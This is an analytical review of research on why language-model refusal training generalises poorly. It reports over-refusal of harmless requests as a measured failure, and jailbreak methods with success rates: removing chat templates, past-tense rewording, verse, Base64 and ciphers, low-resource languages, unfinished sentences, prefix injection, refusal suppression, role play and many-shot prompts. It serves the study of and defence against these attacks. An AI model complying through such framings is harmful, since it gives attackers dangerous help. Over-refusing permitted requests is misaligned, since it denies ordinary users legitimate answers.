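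Besides a format shortcut, the gap may arise because a model without markers treats the user's message as text to continue rather than a request to judge. One model that had refused to help with fake shop reviews continued in the shop owner's voice once the template was removed, then gave advice on making such reviews convincing. Some template dependence also predates the training that Liu and colleagues studied. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, had a gap of 13.8 points before that training and 13.5 points after standard reinforcement learning. This weakness mostly concerns people who run a model themselves, since a hosted chatbot normally adds the template for its users.

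### Training that separates cues from intent

The remedy, DeShortcut-Align, first finds the tokens that most influence a refusal. It hides one token of a harmful request at a time and measures how much the log-probability of the model's refusal changes. It repeats this for three formats, from the bare request to the full template, and averages the results.

It then takes up to 15 of the most influential tokens and has GPT-4o write a harmless request that contains them. For instance, words from a request for insider-trading tips are reused in a question about an academic talk on markets. Another model writes a helpful answer, and the pair is added to the training data. For training by imitation, this added 627 harmless requests to 1,000 harmful ones. In reinforcement learning, the model loses reward if it refuses a harmless request.

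To reduce dependence on format, the method also blocks the model's attention to the template and trains it to give the same safe answer as before. In training by imitation, the total loss is

*ordinary loss + 0.5 × loss with the template hidden*

In reinforcement learning, this extra term applies only to replies that a judge model has scored as safe.

The table compares standard training with DeShortcut-Align on two sizes of DeepSeek-R1. Resistance scores are averages over three sets of harmful requests, and the scores without the template are calculated from the reported averages and gaps. The reasoning score is an average over tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

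| Model and training | Harmful requests resisted with template | Without template | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, imitation, standard | 90.2% | 77.4% | 48.7% | 62.1 |
| 7B, imitation, DeShortcut-Align | 86.1% | 82.5% | 33.7% | 62.8 |
| 7B, reinforcement, standard | 99.9% | 93.4% | 74.3% | 63.9 |
| 7B, reinforcement, DeShortcut-Align | 97.1% | 93.4% | 31.0% | 65.8 |
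| 14B, imitation, standard | 95.4% | 87.8% | 45.0% | 67.5 |
| 14B, imitation, DeShortcut-Align | 88.6% | 84.7% | 22.7% | 70.3 |
| 14B, reinforcement, standard | 99.5% | 87.9% | 42.3% | 73.9 |
| 14B, reinforcement, DeShortcut-Align | 95.0% | 91.3% | 20.3% | 76.6 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that the template gap shrank by 44 to 72 per cent, but it shrank at least partly because the method made the model somewhat easier to attack with the template, its normal format, in all four comparisons. Resistance without the template improved in only two of them, by about 5 and 3 points. For the 7B model in reinforcement learning, it stayed at 93.4 per cent, so the gap shrank only because resistance with the template fell. For the 14B model trained by imitation, resistance fell in both formats.

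The drop in over-refusal is much larger, but the comparison favours the method, because the description of the training data suggests that the standard models saw no harmless requests. In a further experiment on the 7B model, trained by imitation, adding harmless requests built around randomly chosen words cut over-refusal from 48.7 to 35.3 per cent. Using the most influential words instead cut it to 28.0 per cent, so random words achieved about two-thirds of the improvement. The influential words did preserve more resistance to harmful requests, at 85.9 per cent against 80.2 per cent for random words.

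Removing one shortcut can strengthen another. When Liu and colleagues added the harmless requests to reinforcement learning without the template training, the 7B model's template gap rose from 6.5 to 12.9 points. Keywords had become less useful, and the model seems to have relied more on format.

They also tested the keyword explanation directly by taking 150 harmful requests and writing a harmless version of each that kept its sensitive words. The 7B model with standard reinforcement learning refused 98.7 per cent of the harmful requests and 94.7 per cent of the harmless versions. With DeShortcut-Align, the figures were 98.0 and 32.7 per cent. The standard model still solved 91.8 per cent of a set of maths problems, so it was not refusing everything. This is strong evidence that intent had little effect on its refusals when sensitive words were present. The evidence that DeShortcut-Align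 fixes the problem is weaker, because the same procedure produced the harmless requests for both training and testing.

The improved model also resisted 97.7 per cent of attempts by three automated attacks, compared with 92.7 per cent for the standard one. Liu and colleagues overstate this result when they conclude that the model does not rely on other shortcuts. They acknowledge in their limitations that models may still exploit cues such as position or response style.

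### Grammar as a sign of subject matter

Grammar can also become a cue. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied recurring sequences of parts of speech, which they call syntactic templates. If geography questions usually share a grammatical pattern, a model may learn to treat that pattern as a sign of geography. In one example, a model answered "France" to the nonsensical question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern as "Where is Paris located?"

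To test this under controlled conditions, the researchers further trained OLMo-2, an openly available family of models, on about 21,600 facts. Each kind of fact, such as a city's country or a book's genre, had its own sentence pattern. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94 per cent of facts correctly in their usual pattern but only 40 per cent in a pattern from another subject. When they kept the usual pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, the model still gave the original answer 93 per cent of the time.

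When random words filled the same grammatical pattern, however, the figure fell to 13 per cent. The effect apparently depended on some familiar wording as well as grammar, so it was weaker than the Paris example suggests.

The researchers found similar drops in existing models, but that evidence is less reliable. When they replaced words with synonyms in a sentiment task on short texts, GPT-4o scored 69 per cent with its "in-domain" patterns and 36 per cent with the others. They counted a pattern as in-domain if the model already answered correctly with it, so some difference was expected. They also acknowledge that they could not confirm what data GPT-4o was trained on.

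To test refusals, Shaib and colleagues took 1,000 harmful requests and added stock phrases, and variants of them, from other kinds of training data. Some phrases came from step-by-step reasoning exercises, a part of the data that contained no refusals, and others came from mathematics. Without the added phrases, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 chat model refused 40 per cent of the requests.

| Version of the added phrase | Reasoning phrase before the request | Reasoning phrase after it | Maths phrase before the request | Maths phrase after it |
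|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 2.5% | 12.9% | 48.1% | 65.2% |
| Synonyms | 35.7% | 38.2% | 25.1% | 66.2% |
| Opposites | 19.5% | 25.9% | 18.9% | 49.4% |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 34.9% | 27.1% | 54.5% | 78.5% |
| Random words with the same grammar | 21.5% | 54.9% | 44.9% | 50.5% |

The original reasoning phrase almost eliminated refusals, which shows that a cue unrelated to the request can switch them off. Grammar was not the main cue, since refusals returned to 35.7 per cent when synonyms replaced the original words but kept the grammatical pattern. Shaib and colleagues write that the maths phrases also reduced refusals, though less severely, but these phrases increased refusals in eight of the ten cases. The exact wording of a familiar exercise seems to explain the results better than a link between grammar and subject. The experiment measured refusals, not harmful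 answers, so a model that started an unrelated exercise would count as not refusing even though it may not have helped the attacker.

### Harmful requests in the past tense

Changing a request's tense is a cleaner test because it leaves most of the words alone. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn 100 harmful requests into questions about the past. They made 20 attempts per request and counted a success if GPT-4 judged at least one reply harmful. The results describe models that are now old.

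| Model | Direct request | Past tense, 20 attempts | Future tense, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |

A single past-tense attempt already worked for 57 per cent of the requests to GPT-4o, so repeated attempts explain only part of the increase. The measured success rate also depended on the judge. With a stricter judge based on Llama 3, the rate for GPT-4o after 20 attempts was 65 per cent.

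The attack worked less well for harassment, disinformation and sexual content than for hacking or fraud. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests of the first three kinds contain more conspicuous words, which can often trigger a refusal on their own, whatever the tense. If so, the models were relying partly on keywords and partly on the form of the question.

"Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?" suggests two reasons why the past tense worked better than the future tense. Safety training may have included more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, leaving the past tense poorly covered. Or the models may have learned a shortcut, that questions about the past are usually harmless history. Lack of coverage is clearly at least part of the problem, because training GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 of the requests fixed the problem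 when the model was tested on the other 50.

| Share of refusal examples in the training mix | Past-tense attack success, 20 attempts | Borderline harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The borderline requests covered the same topics as the harmful ones but were not specially written in the past tense, so the test doesn't show whether the model learned to recognise harmful intent in past-tense questions or just learned to refuse questions because they were in the past tense. Asking it harmless questions about history would have shown which.

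### Harmful requests in verse

For *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each ending in an explicit harmful instruction. They sent each poem once to 25 models from nine companies, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, 62 per cent of the replies were unsafe.

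Skilled writing might have explained that result, so they also used fixed instructions to have DeepSeek-R1 convert 1,200 standard harmful prompts into verse. About 43 per cent of these attempts succeeded. This larger test allows a proper comparison with the prose originals, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the difference. The success rate for verse is up to 18 times higher than for prose in the abstract, but up to three times higher in the introduction.

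The definition of success was broad, since "affirmative or compliant engagement" with a harmful request could count as unsafe even without usable instructions. Three models judged the replies. People checked a sample of 600 and mostly agreed with the judgments, but all three judges were also among the models being tested. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) noted soon afterwards that the work had not yet passed peer review.

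Bisconti and colleagues argue that poetry disrupts the pattern-matching on which safeguards depend. Their results fit that explanation, but verse is also rare in safety training, so the results could equally reflect a gap in what the training covered. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could use the same poetic style for requests that vary in how openly they state the harm. If style is the cue, even blunt requests should succeed. Testing only harmless requests in verse would not be enough, because a model that treats poetry as a sign of safety would answer them just like a model that understands them.

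A follow-up, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), reports that hiding harmful content in stories worked 71.3 per cent of the time across 26 models, from 33 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen3-Max and Llama 4 Scout. The poems had worked at most 10 per cent of the time on some of OpenAI's smaller models, but the stories worked 35 to 57 per cent of the time on the company's models. Resistance to one style evidently did not carry over to the other. Even the models that refused rarely identified the harmful content, which suggests that some were reacting to an unusual request without understanding it. Such refusals count as successes in a safety test, although they may come from the same kind of surface rule that causes failures elsewhere.

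Writing a request in a rare language or encoding also changes its surface without changing its intent, but the main question in these cases is whether safety training covered such inputs at all.

### When the cue is real evidence

Rewording a request can also change what it probably means. Most people who ask how something dangerous happened in the past are interested in history, while someone who asks for instructions is more likely to want to use them. A model that answers the historical question more readily is using real evidence about its users. That evidence becomes misleading when attackers choose their wording to exploit this, just as legitimate-sounding words stopped being a sign of legitimate email once spammers began adding them.

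A general account of past events may be harmless, but working instructions are dangerous whatever the tense of the question. The o1 models often gave generic information in reply to past-tense requests, and the stricter judge counted 50 per cent of the attacks on o1-preview as successful, while GPT-4 counted 78 per cent. In summaries of their reasoning, the models sometimes acknowledged that a request might be harmful, then answered because it was historical. They had recognised the danger in those cases but were too permissive with historical questions.

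Benchmarks for over-refusal have ambiguous cases too. *CourtGuard* (2026) attributes disagreements over *XSTest* labels either to over-refusal or to real ambiguity, such as whether personal information is public. Developers may also deliberately accept some over-refusal. Röttger and colleagues think it can be reasonable to refuse requests for harmful material in fiction, because attackers could otherwise put any request into a story.

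A deliberate policy should at least treat similar requests alike, but the models tested in *XSTest* often did not. Without its system prompt, Llama 2 explained how to build a weapon in the game Minecraft but refused to help a user beat their partner at checkers. Mistral's model with the safety prompt refused to justify discrimination against Romani and non-binary people but justified it against disabled and trans people. It seems unlikely that a developer chose either of these boundaries.

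## Kinds of input that safety training did not cover

Pre-training exposes a language model to many languages, source code, ciphers and half-finished sentences, while most examples in safety training are ordinary questions in English. *Jailbroken* calls this gap mismatched generalization.

A model gives no harmful answer to a request it can't read, though it may not refuse either. When it can read a request written in an unusual form, what it learned about refusing may not carry over. Attackers therefore look for forms that the model reads well enough to answer but that safety training did not cover, so a model can become easier to attack as it learns to read more forms.

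*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* distinguishes this gap from a lack of robustness, where safety training included a kind of harmful request but with too few examples for the model to keep refusing when the request changes slightly. Outsiders can rarely tell which they have found, because companies seldom publish their safety training data.

### Thirty methods against three chatbots

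In *Jailbroken*, Wei and colleagues tested three models from the spring of 2023: GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo from OpenAI, and Claude v1.3 from Anthropic. They took 32 harmful requests from the companies' own searches for weaknesses and applied 30 methods to each, including a control that left the request unchanged. Some methods hid the request in a form that safety training had probably missed. Others relied on competing objectives, the conflict between being helpful and being safe. The researchers labelled each reply by hand as an on-topic answer, a refusal or unclear, but didn't score the answers for accuracy.

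GPT-4 answered 3 per cent of the unchanged requests and Claude answered none. The best method, which combined several techniques, worked for 94 per cent of requests to GPT-4 and 81 per cent of those to Claude. For every request, at least one method worked on each of the three models. The researchers then tried the three best methods on 317 new requests that both GPT-4 and Claude had refused when asked directly. At least one of the three worked for 96 per cent of these on GPT-4 and 99 per cent on Claude.

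Their clearest example of mismatched generalization used Base64, a standard way to write any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. They encoded the request and asked for an encoded reply.

| Model | On-topic answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 6% | 91% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer against Base64 attacks only because it couldn't read Base64. Wei and colleagues also concluded that encoding the request mattered more than encoding the reply, but they had little evidence for this. GPT-4 answered 9 per cent of the 32 requests when only the request was encoded and 6 per cent when only the reply was encoded, a difference of one request. For Claude the difference was also one request, in the opposite direction.

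Training a model to resist one kind of attack may not protect it against others. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack on it failed, including one that worked for 75 per cent of requests to GPT-4. Claude even refused a harmless question presented in the same way, but other kinds of attack still worked.

Wei and colleagues predicted that larger models and more data alone would not close such gaps. GPT-4 could not yet reliably follow instructions in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. They thought GPT-5 might be able to, and that each new ability would need its own protection. They therefore argued for "safety-capability parity", the principle that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that can't decode Base64 can't recognise a harmful request written in it.

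### Encodings

Known gaps can close quickly. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, repeated the Base64 attack on a later version of GPT-4, and it worked for only one of 520 requests (0.19 per cent). They suspected that OpenAI had added protection against it. The result doesn't contradict the prediction about scale, because training a model against a specific attack is different from making it larger.

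Base64 still has some effect on openly available models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested 150 harmful requests encoded in Base64 on two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. About 21 per cent of replies from the 14-billion-parameter version and 18 per cent from the 32-billion-parameter version scored above 0.3 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The paper left out Llama 3.1 8B because that model couldn't decode Base64, and left out ROT13 because none of the models could read it.

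Attackers have also turned to other ciphers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, the British and American AI safety institutes and published research. Nineteen of them used ciphers to disguise the request and the reply. These jailbreaks were selected from attacks devised by experts and researchers, so the count doesn't show how often ciphers succeed, but ciphers evidently remain a standard part of serious attempts.

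A detector that reads the model's internal activity may partly avoid the problem that Wei and colleagues described, because it can use whatever the model has decoded. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested this with five ciphers. After further training taught Llama 3.1 to read them, a detector that had not been retrained scored 98.9 per cent at distinguishing harmful from harmless inputs in cipher, against 99.9 per cent in plain text, on a measure where 50 per cent is guessing. The model's own refusals may not necessarily improve in the same way, since recognising harm and refusing are separate steps.

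### Languages

Yong and colleagues used Google Translate to put 520 requests into twelve languages, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the replies back into English. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to about 1 per cent of the requests in English, 53 per cent in Zulu and 43 per cent in Scots Gaelic. Hmong and Guarani worked less often, at 29 and 16 per cent, mainly because about two-thirds of the replies were unclear, with GPT-4 often just naming the language or translating the request.

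At least one of these four languages worked for 79 per cent of the requests. All four are low-resource languages, which have little digital text. The figure was 22 per cent for four languages with a moderate amount of text, such as Thai and Ukrainian, and 11 per cent for four with a lot, such as Italian and Hindi. Each figure allows four attempts per request, but the large difference between the groups is what one would expect if safety training had covered the major languages better.

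Translating a harmful request into a low-resource language now works much less often. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10 per cent of single-turn requests in any language, peaking at 17.4 per cent in isiZulu. An earlier study had found a rate of 83 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo in Kiswahili. The new test used only the 47 requests with the best machine translations, so small differences between languages mean little.

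Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reports a much larger gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90 per cent of harmful requests in English but only 35 to 55 per cent in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala. However, the study used only 14 requests per language, and the English ones were blunt while the others were often framed as fiction, history or folklore. The scoring also looked for English refusal phrases, so it could count a refusal in Yoruba as a harmful answer. The study therefore can't separate the effect of language from the effects of framing and scoring.

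*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent large comparison. It combines translations of standard harmful requests with versions adapted to African settings and new requests. It has a separate count for off-target replies, which neither refuse nor give the harmful content. The African figures below are averages over six languages.

| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, African languages | Refused, English | Refused, African languages | Off-target, English | Off-target, African languages |
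|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 90.7% | 83.1% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9% | 7.5% | 80.7% | 79.9% | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 2.4% | 76.0% | 53.6% | 21.9% | 44.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 81.0% | 43.4% | 5.0% | 24.0% |
| Average of all models | 15.8% | 17.2% | 78.1% | 62.7% | 6.1% | 20.1% |

Refusals fell by 15 percentage points on average, but off-target replies rose by nearly as much. Among the remaining replies, the harmful share rose from about 17 to 22 per cent. Excluding off-target replies assumes that the model failed to understand the request, which isn't always right. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave many off-target replies even in English, so it may sometimes avoid a harmful request without openly refusing.

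The averages hide large differences between models. When Akinode and colleagues translated the standard requests from English into Yoruba, the share that Claude Haiku 4.5 answered harmfully rose from 2 to 58 per cent, while the share for the larger Claude Opus 4.8 rose only from 2 to 7 per cent. The researchers also found more harmful answers to the culturally adapted requests, which they attribute to the African context. But the adapted requests drew more harmful answers in English too, where GPT-4o's share rose from 3 to 23 per cent, so their content may have mattered as much as the language.

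When a newer model understands a language better, it can give harmful answers to requests that its predecessor misunderstood. On the new requests in Amharic, 50 per cent of Grok-3's replies were off-target and 13 per cent were harmful. For its successor, Grok-4.3, the figures were 27 and 18 per cent. Wei and colleagues feared this pattern, but it isn't inevitable, because both kinds of reply became less common between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on the same requests. Differences of a few points are uncertain because the model that judged the replies agreed with native speakers 80 per cent of the time in Swahili but only 57 per cent in Amharic.

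### Images

Many chatbots accept pictures as well as text, but safety training that uses only written requests doesn't establish how a model should treat the same words in an image. Attackers can try to exploit this gap by putting a request in an image, much as spammers put their text inside pictures to get past text filters.

*From LLMs to MLLMs* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2024) surveys attacks of this kind. Some turn a written request into a picture, varying the fonts, colours and backgrounds. Others add visual noise, calculated from the model's gradients, to an ordinary image. Wang and colleagues class both as mismatched generalization, but the second kind more closely resembles the tiny pixel changes that fool image classifiers. A model could be vulnerable to it even after extensive safety training on images.

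The survey describes MM-SafetyBench, a test set of 5,040 text-image pairs, but reports no success rates, so it documents the kinds of attack without showing how large the gap is. It also notes that most test images are openly harmful, which makes them easier to detect than images with subtler cues.

### Long conversations

A model can follow a conversation over many turns, but safety training on single requests doesn't teach it to recognise harm that builds up gradually. An attacker can spread a harmful request over several messages, each of which looks acceptable by itself.

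Marx and Dunaiski's second test used 55 conversations from a collection in which people had already jailbroken other models. They sent the attacker's messages one at a time, without adapting them to the replies. In English, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave harmful answers in 52.7 per cent of conversations and GPT-4o-mini in 83.6 per cent. These rates are far higher than for single requests, but the two tests used different requests, and the conversations had been chosen because they had worked before. The models date from 2024, so the figures may not describe newer ones.

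Attacks succeeded less often in isiXhosa and isiZulu, where replies were more often unrelated or meaningless. Marx and Dunaiski then had native speakers correct the opening message and continue the conversation themselves, adapting to what the model wrote. The average success rate across the five languages, including English, rose from 59.8 to 75.8 per cent. The rate in English rose from 72.7 to 88.1 per cent with no translation involved, so much of the improvement probably came from people adapting their messages, although Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor.

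### Unfinished text

Pre-training makes a model very good at completing unfinished sentences, but safety training mostly uses complete requests. Kim, Park and Choi (2026) tested what happens when a harmful request stops mid-sentence in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*.

The researchers wrote 210 harmful questions in seven categories and made unfinished versions by replacing the question mark with a comma and adding a phrase that invites a continuation. They used nine kinds of phrase, including ones that introduce a method, a numbered list, an example or a correction. The main tests used openly available models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, and another model scored each reply for harmfulness from 0 to 1.

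Kim and colleagues counted any score above zero as a success, which gave success rates of 26.4 per cent for complete questions and 38.4 per cent for unfinished ones. That threshold is too low, because the judge's instructions describe scores up to 0.2 as containing no harmful content. With a threshold of 0.5, the rates were 13.8 and 25.0 per cent, so the gap was about the same. People who checked Llama 3.1 8B's replies to one kind of phrase also found harm more often with unfinished questions (47.1 per cent) than with complete ones (24.8 per cent).

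The model often completed the harmful sentence before refusing to help. When the researchers also told it not to end the sentence, the refusal came even later. Refusing mid-sentence would make the sentence incoherent, and pre-training strongly favours coherent text.

The kind of phrase made a large difference. Phrases that introduced a method or a numbered list were the most effective at eliciting harmful answers, while those that signalled a hypothetical case or a correction made the models safer than the complete question did. An unfinished sentence is therefore dangerous only if it makes a harmful continuation more natural than a refusal.

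Kim and colleagues then tested whether training on some phrases would protect against others. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse at once, using 1,000 unfinished harmful requests that ended in a bare comma, a phrase introducing an example, or a phrase introducing a method. The training gave strong protection only against the method phrase. The example phrase worked about as well as before, even though it was in the training data. Of the kinds of phrase not in the data, only the numbered list became clearly less effective, and several became more effective.

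The researchers suggest that the model learned to treat phrases that introduce a method as a signal to refuse, because they are distinctive, whereas "for example" is common in harmless text. If so, training meant to cover a corner case taught the model a new rule based on surface wording. Qwen3-4B, which tended to reinterpret harmful requests safely rather than refuse them, gave worse and more often harmful replies after the same training. The researchers tried only one training recipe, so a larger and more varied set of examples might work better.

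The researchers also adjusted individual units inside the models during generation. Strengthening units that are active at the ends of sentences led to more immediate refusals, but strengthening them too much made the models produce unrelated text.

This weakness matters most for people who run a model on their own computer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the chat template (the hidden markers around a user's message) reduced the difference between complete and unfinished requests from 25 points to 1.5. Qwen3-4B did worse with its template, at 42.4 per cent for complete requests and 65.5 per cent for unfinished ones. GPT-4o, which users can reach only through OpenAI's services, averaged a harmfulness score of at most 0.041 for any kind of phrase.

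### Combinations of known techniques

Safety training may cover several techniques separately but not together. In *Jailbroken*, three simple techniques worked on 22, 25 and 34 per cent of requests to GPT-4 when used separately, and on 56 per cent when combined. Ten techniques can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. As the list of techniques grows, developers soon can't collect examples of every combination, while attackers can use a program to assemble them.

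*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, by researchers at Aladdin Security, tested an attack on gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to run. The attack combined a comparison of good and bad answers, an expert role for the model, and a request that it rate its own confidence. The researchers used ten requests in each of seven categories of harm.

| Techniques used | Categories in which the attack succeeded | Reported success rate |
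|---|---|---|
| Comparison only | 1 of 7 | 14.3% |
| Comparison and expert role | 2 of 7 | 28.6% |
| Expert role and self-rating | 3 of 7 | 42.9% |
| Comparison and self-rating | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |
| All three | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |

The paper defines its success rate as the share of harmful replies, but every percentage in the table is the number of successful categories divided by seven. The rise from 14.3 to 71.4 per cent therefore means success in four more categories, and the table does not show how many of the 70 requests worked. Adding the expert role to the other two techniques made no difference. The paper also describes all three techniques as weak on their own, but the comparison is the only one the table reports by itself, so the self-rating request might account for much of the effect.

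The researchers argue that the extra tasks overload the model and leave it too little capacity to judge safety, but they didn't test this with equally demanding tasks unrelated to the attack. The combinations may instead have worked because they were unfamiliar, or because the comparison made harmful text seem appropriate. The researchers also didn't train the model on some combinations and test it on others, so the study can't show whether such training would protect against new ones.

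Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense requests protected it against new requests in that tense, but Kim and colleagues' training on some kinds of unfinished sentence mostly failed to protect against other kinds. Refusal seems to carry over more easily to new subjects in a familiar form than to new forms, although two experiments with different models can't establish a general rule.

### A Go program with a blind spot

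The board game Go provides a similar case. KataGo, a program that plays at a superhuman level, learned by playing against itself, so its training concentrated on positions that arise between two strong players. These rarely include large groups of stones that form a ring. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an opponent to steer KataGo into such positions, which the program misjudged badly. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), opponents trained this way won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo, yet human amateurs could beat them easily.

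In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08 per cent of its practice games started from positions where the ring attack was already under way. KataGo gradually became immune to the original opponent. The researchers then trained that opponent further against the improved KataGo, and the opponent started winning again, although each gain in its win rate took more computing power than before.

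The developers later added more of these positions, which eventually made up a few tenths of a per cent of practice games. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that KataGo could still be beaten. One new opponent won 91 per cent of games against the strongest version from the end of 2023 without using a ring. It repeatedly got KataGo to give away two stones. This attack worked less well when KataGo searched more positions before each move, but a human expert reproduced the paper's attacks by hand.

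KataGo's skill was real, but it had been measured on the kinds of position that strong players reach. Self-play may have helped to hide the weakness, since neither side could exploit a ring and so neither gained by building one. The repairs worked against the attack they were made for, but a search then found new attacks that succeeded. Similarly, a language model that refuses every jailbreak on an old list could still be vulnerable to new ones.

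The comparison with refusal has limits. The attack on Go makes the program play badly, whereas a jailbreak is useful to the attacker only if the model remains competent. The rules of Go also determine who has won, so KataGo can learn from any new position without human labels. No such rules determine whether a request is harmful, so developers have to rely on human judgment or on another model that may have the same gaps.

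A chatbot is in some ways more exposed to unusual inputs than the Go program KataGo, because a user can type one directly, while KataGo's opponent has to reach an unusual position through legal moves. But a chatbot can decline a request it doesn't recognise, whereas KataGo has to play on in any position. Declining all such requests would close many gaps, but it would also mean refusing harmless users who write in Yoruba or paste in encoded text.

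## How refusal is decided inside the model and how a prompt overrides it

Some jailbreaks work even when the harmful request is in plain English, which safety training covers well. *Jailbroken* attributes many of them to competing objectives, where the goal of refusing harmful requests conflicts with the model's other goals. An attacker looks for a prompt where refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction, breaking a role or interrupting a pattern.

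The training objective already contains this trade-off. For InstructGPT it had roughly the form

*reward − β · (divergence from the earlier model) + γ · (fit to pre-training text)*

The reward favours replies that people prefer, including refusals of harmful requests. The other two terms, weighted by β and γ, keep the model close to what it learned before. Even during safety training, they discourage a refusal that would be a very unlikely continuation of the text so far. *Jailbroken* concludes that a larger model trained with the same objective would still have this weakness.

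The study tests this idea with two kinds of attack. In prefix injection, the attacker tells the model to start its reply with an eager phrase that a refusal rarely follows. In refusal suppression, the attacker forbids the usual wording of refusals. Each attack has a control that keeps the form of the instruction but removes the conflict.

| Instruction added to the 32 harmful requests | GPT-4 answered | Claude v1.3 answered |
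|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% |
| Open with an eager phrase | 22% | 0% |
| Open with a neutral greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Avoid the wording of refusals | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules reversed | 0% | 0% |

On GPT-4, the eager phrase worked on five more requests than the greeting, and refusal suppression worked on eight more than its control. The content of the instruction evidently mattered, though the evidence is thin for prefix injection, which never worked on Claude.

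Role play adds an instruction to stay in character, which can conflict with refusing. One role-play prompt worked for 97 per cent of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but failed on Claude, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play. Training can therefore make a model refuse in a particular conflict, even if the general trade-off remains.

### Examples that establish a pattern

A prompt can also set up a pattern that a refusal would break. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues filled prompts with invented dialogues in which an assistant answered harmful questions, and put the real request at the end. The attack relies on in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. It became practical as the longest prompts that models accept grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as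 10 million during 2023.

Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. The rate of harmful replies was still rising at nearly 70,000 tokens. On questions about malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B to adopt the harmful behaviour.

The effect followed a power law:

*average of −log P(harmful reply) = C·n^(−α) + K*

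Here *n* is the number of examples, and a lower value means a more successful attack. *C* sets how hard the attack is at the start, *α* sets how fast it improves with more examples, and *K* is a floor on the value. If *K* is zero, the attacker needs *(C/L)^(1/α)* examples to lower the value to *L*. If *α* is also 0.5 and safety training doubles *C*, the attacker needs four times as many examples. This helps if prompts are short but only postpones the attack if they can be very long.

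Ordinary safety training had much the same effect in the experiments, raising *C* while leaving *α* roughly unchanged. Training on many-shot prompts with up to ten examples had the same result when the researchers tested the model on prompts with up to 30. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) points out that limiting prompt length would stop the attack, but the limit would also prevent everyone else from using long prompts.

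Harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, also followed power laws, so Anil and colleagues suspect that the attack exploits ordinary in-context learning. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models also needed fewer examples. But similar curves can have different causes, and the researchers found two distinct mechanisms in a simplified model that both produce a power law.

A Bayesian account treats the examples as evidence. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026), which concerns models that accept images as well as text, supposes that a model has a safe mode and a harmful mode. If *λ* is the initial probability of the safe mode, then in the simplest case

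*log-odds of the harmful mode = total evidence from the examples − log(λ / (1 − λ))*

With *λ* at 0.999, the last term is about 6.9. If each example contributes 0.1, the attacker needs 69 of them to reach even odds. If safety training makes the harmful mode a thousand times less likely at the start, the number rises only to 138.

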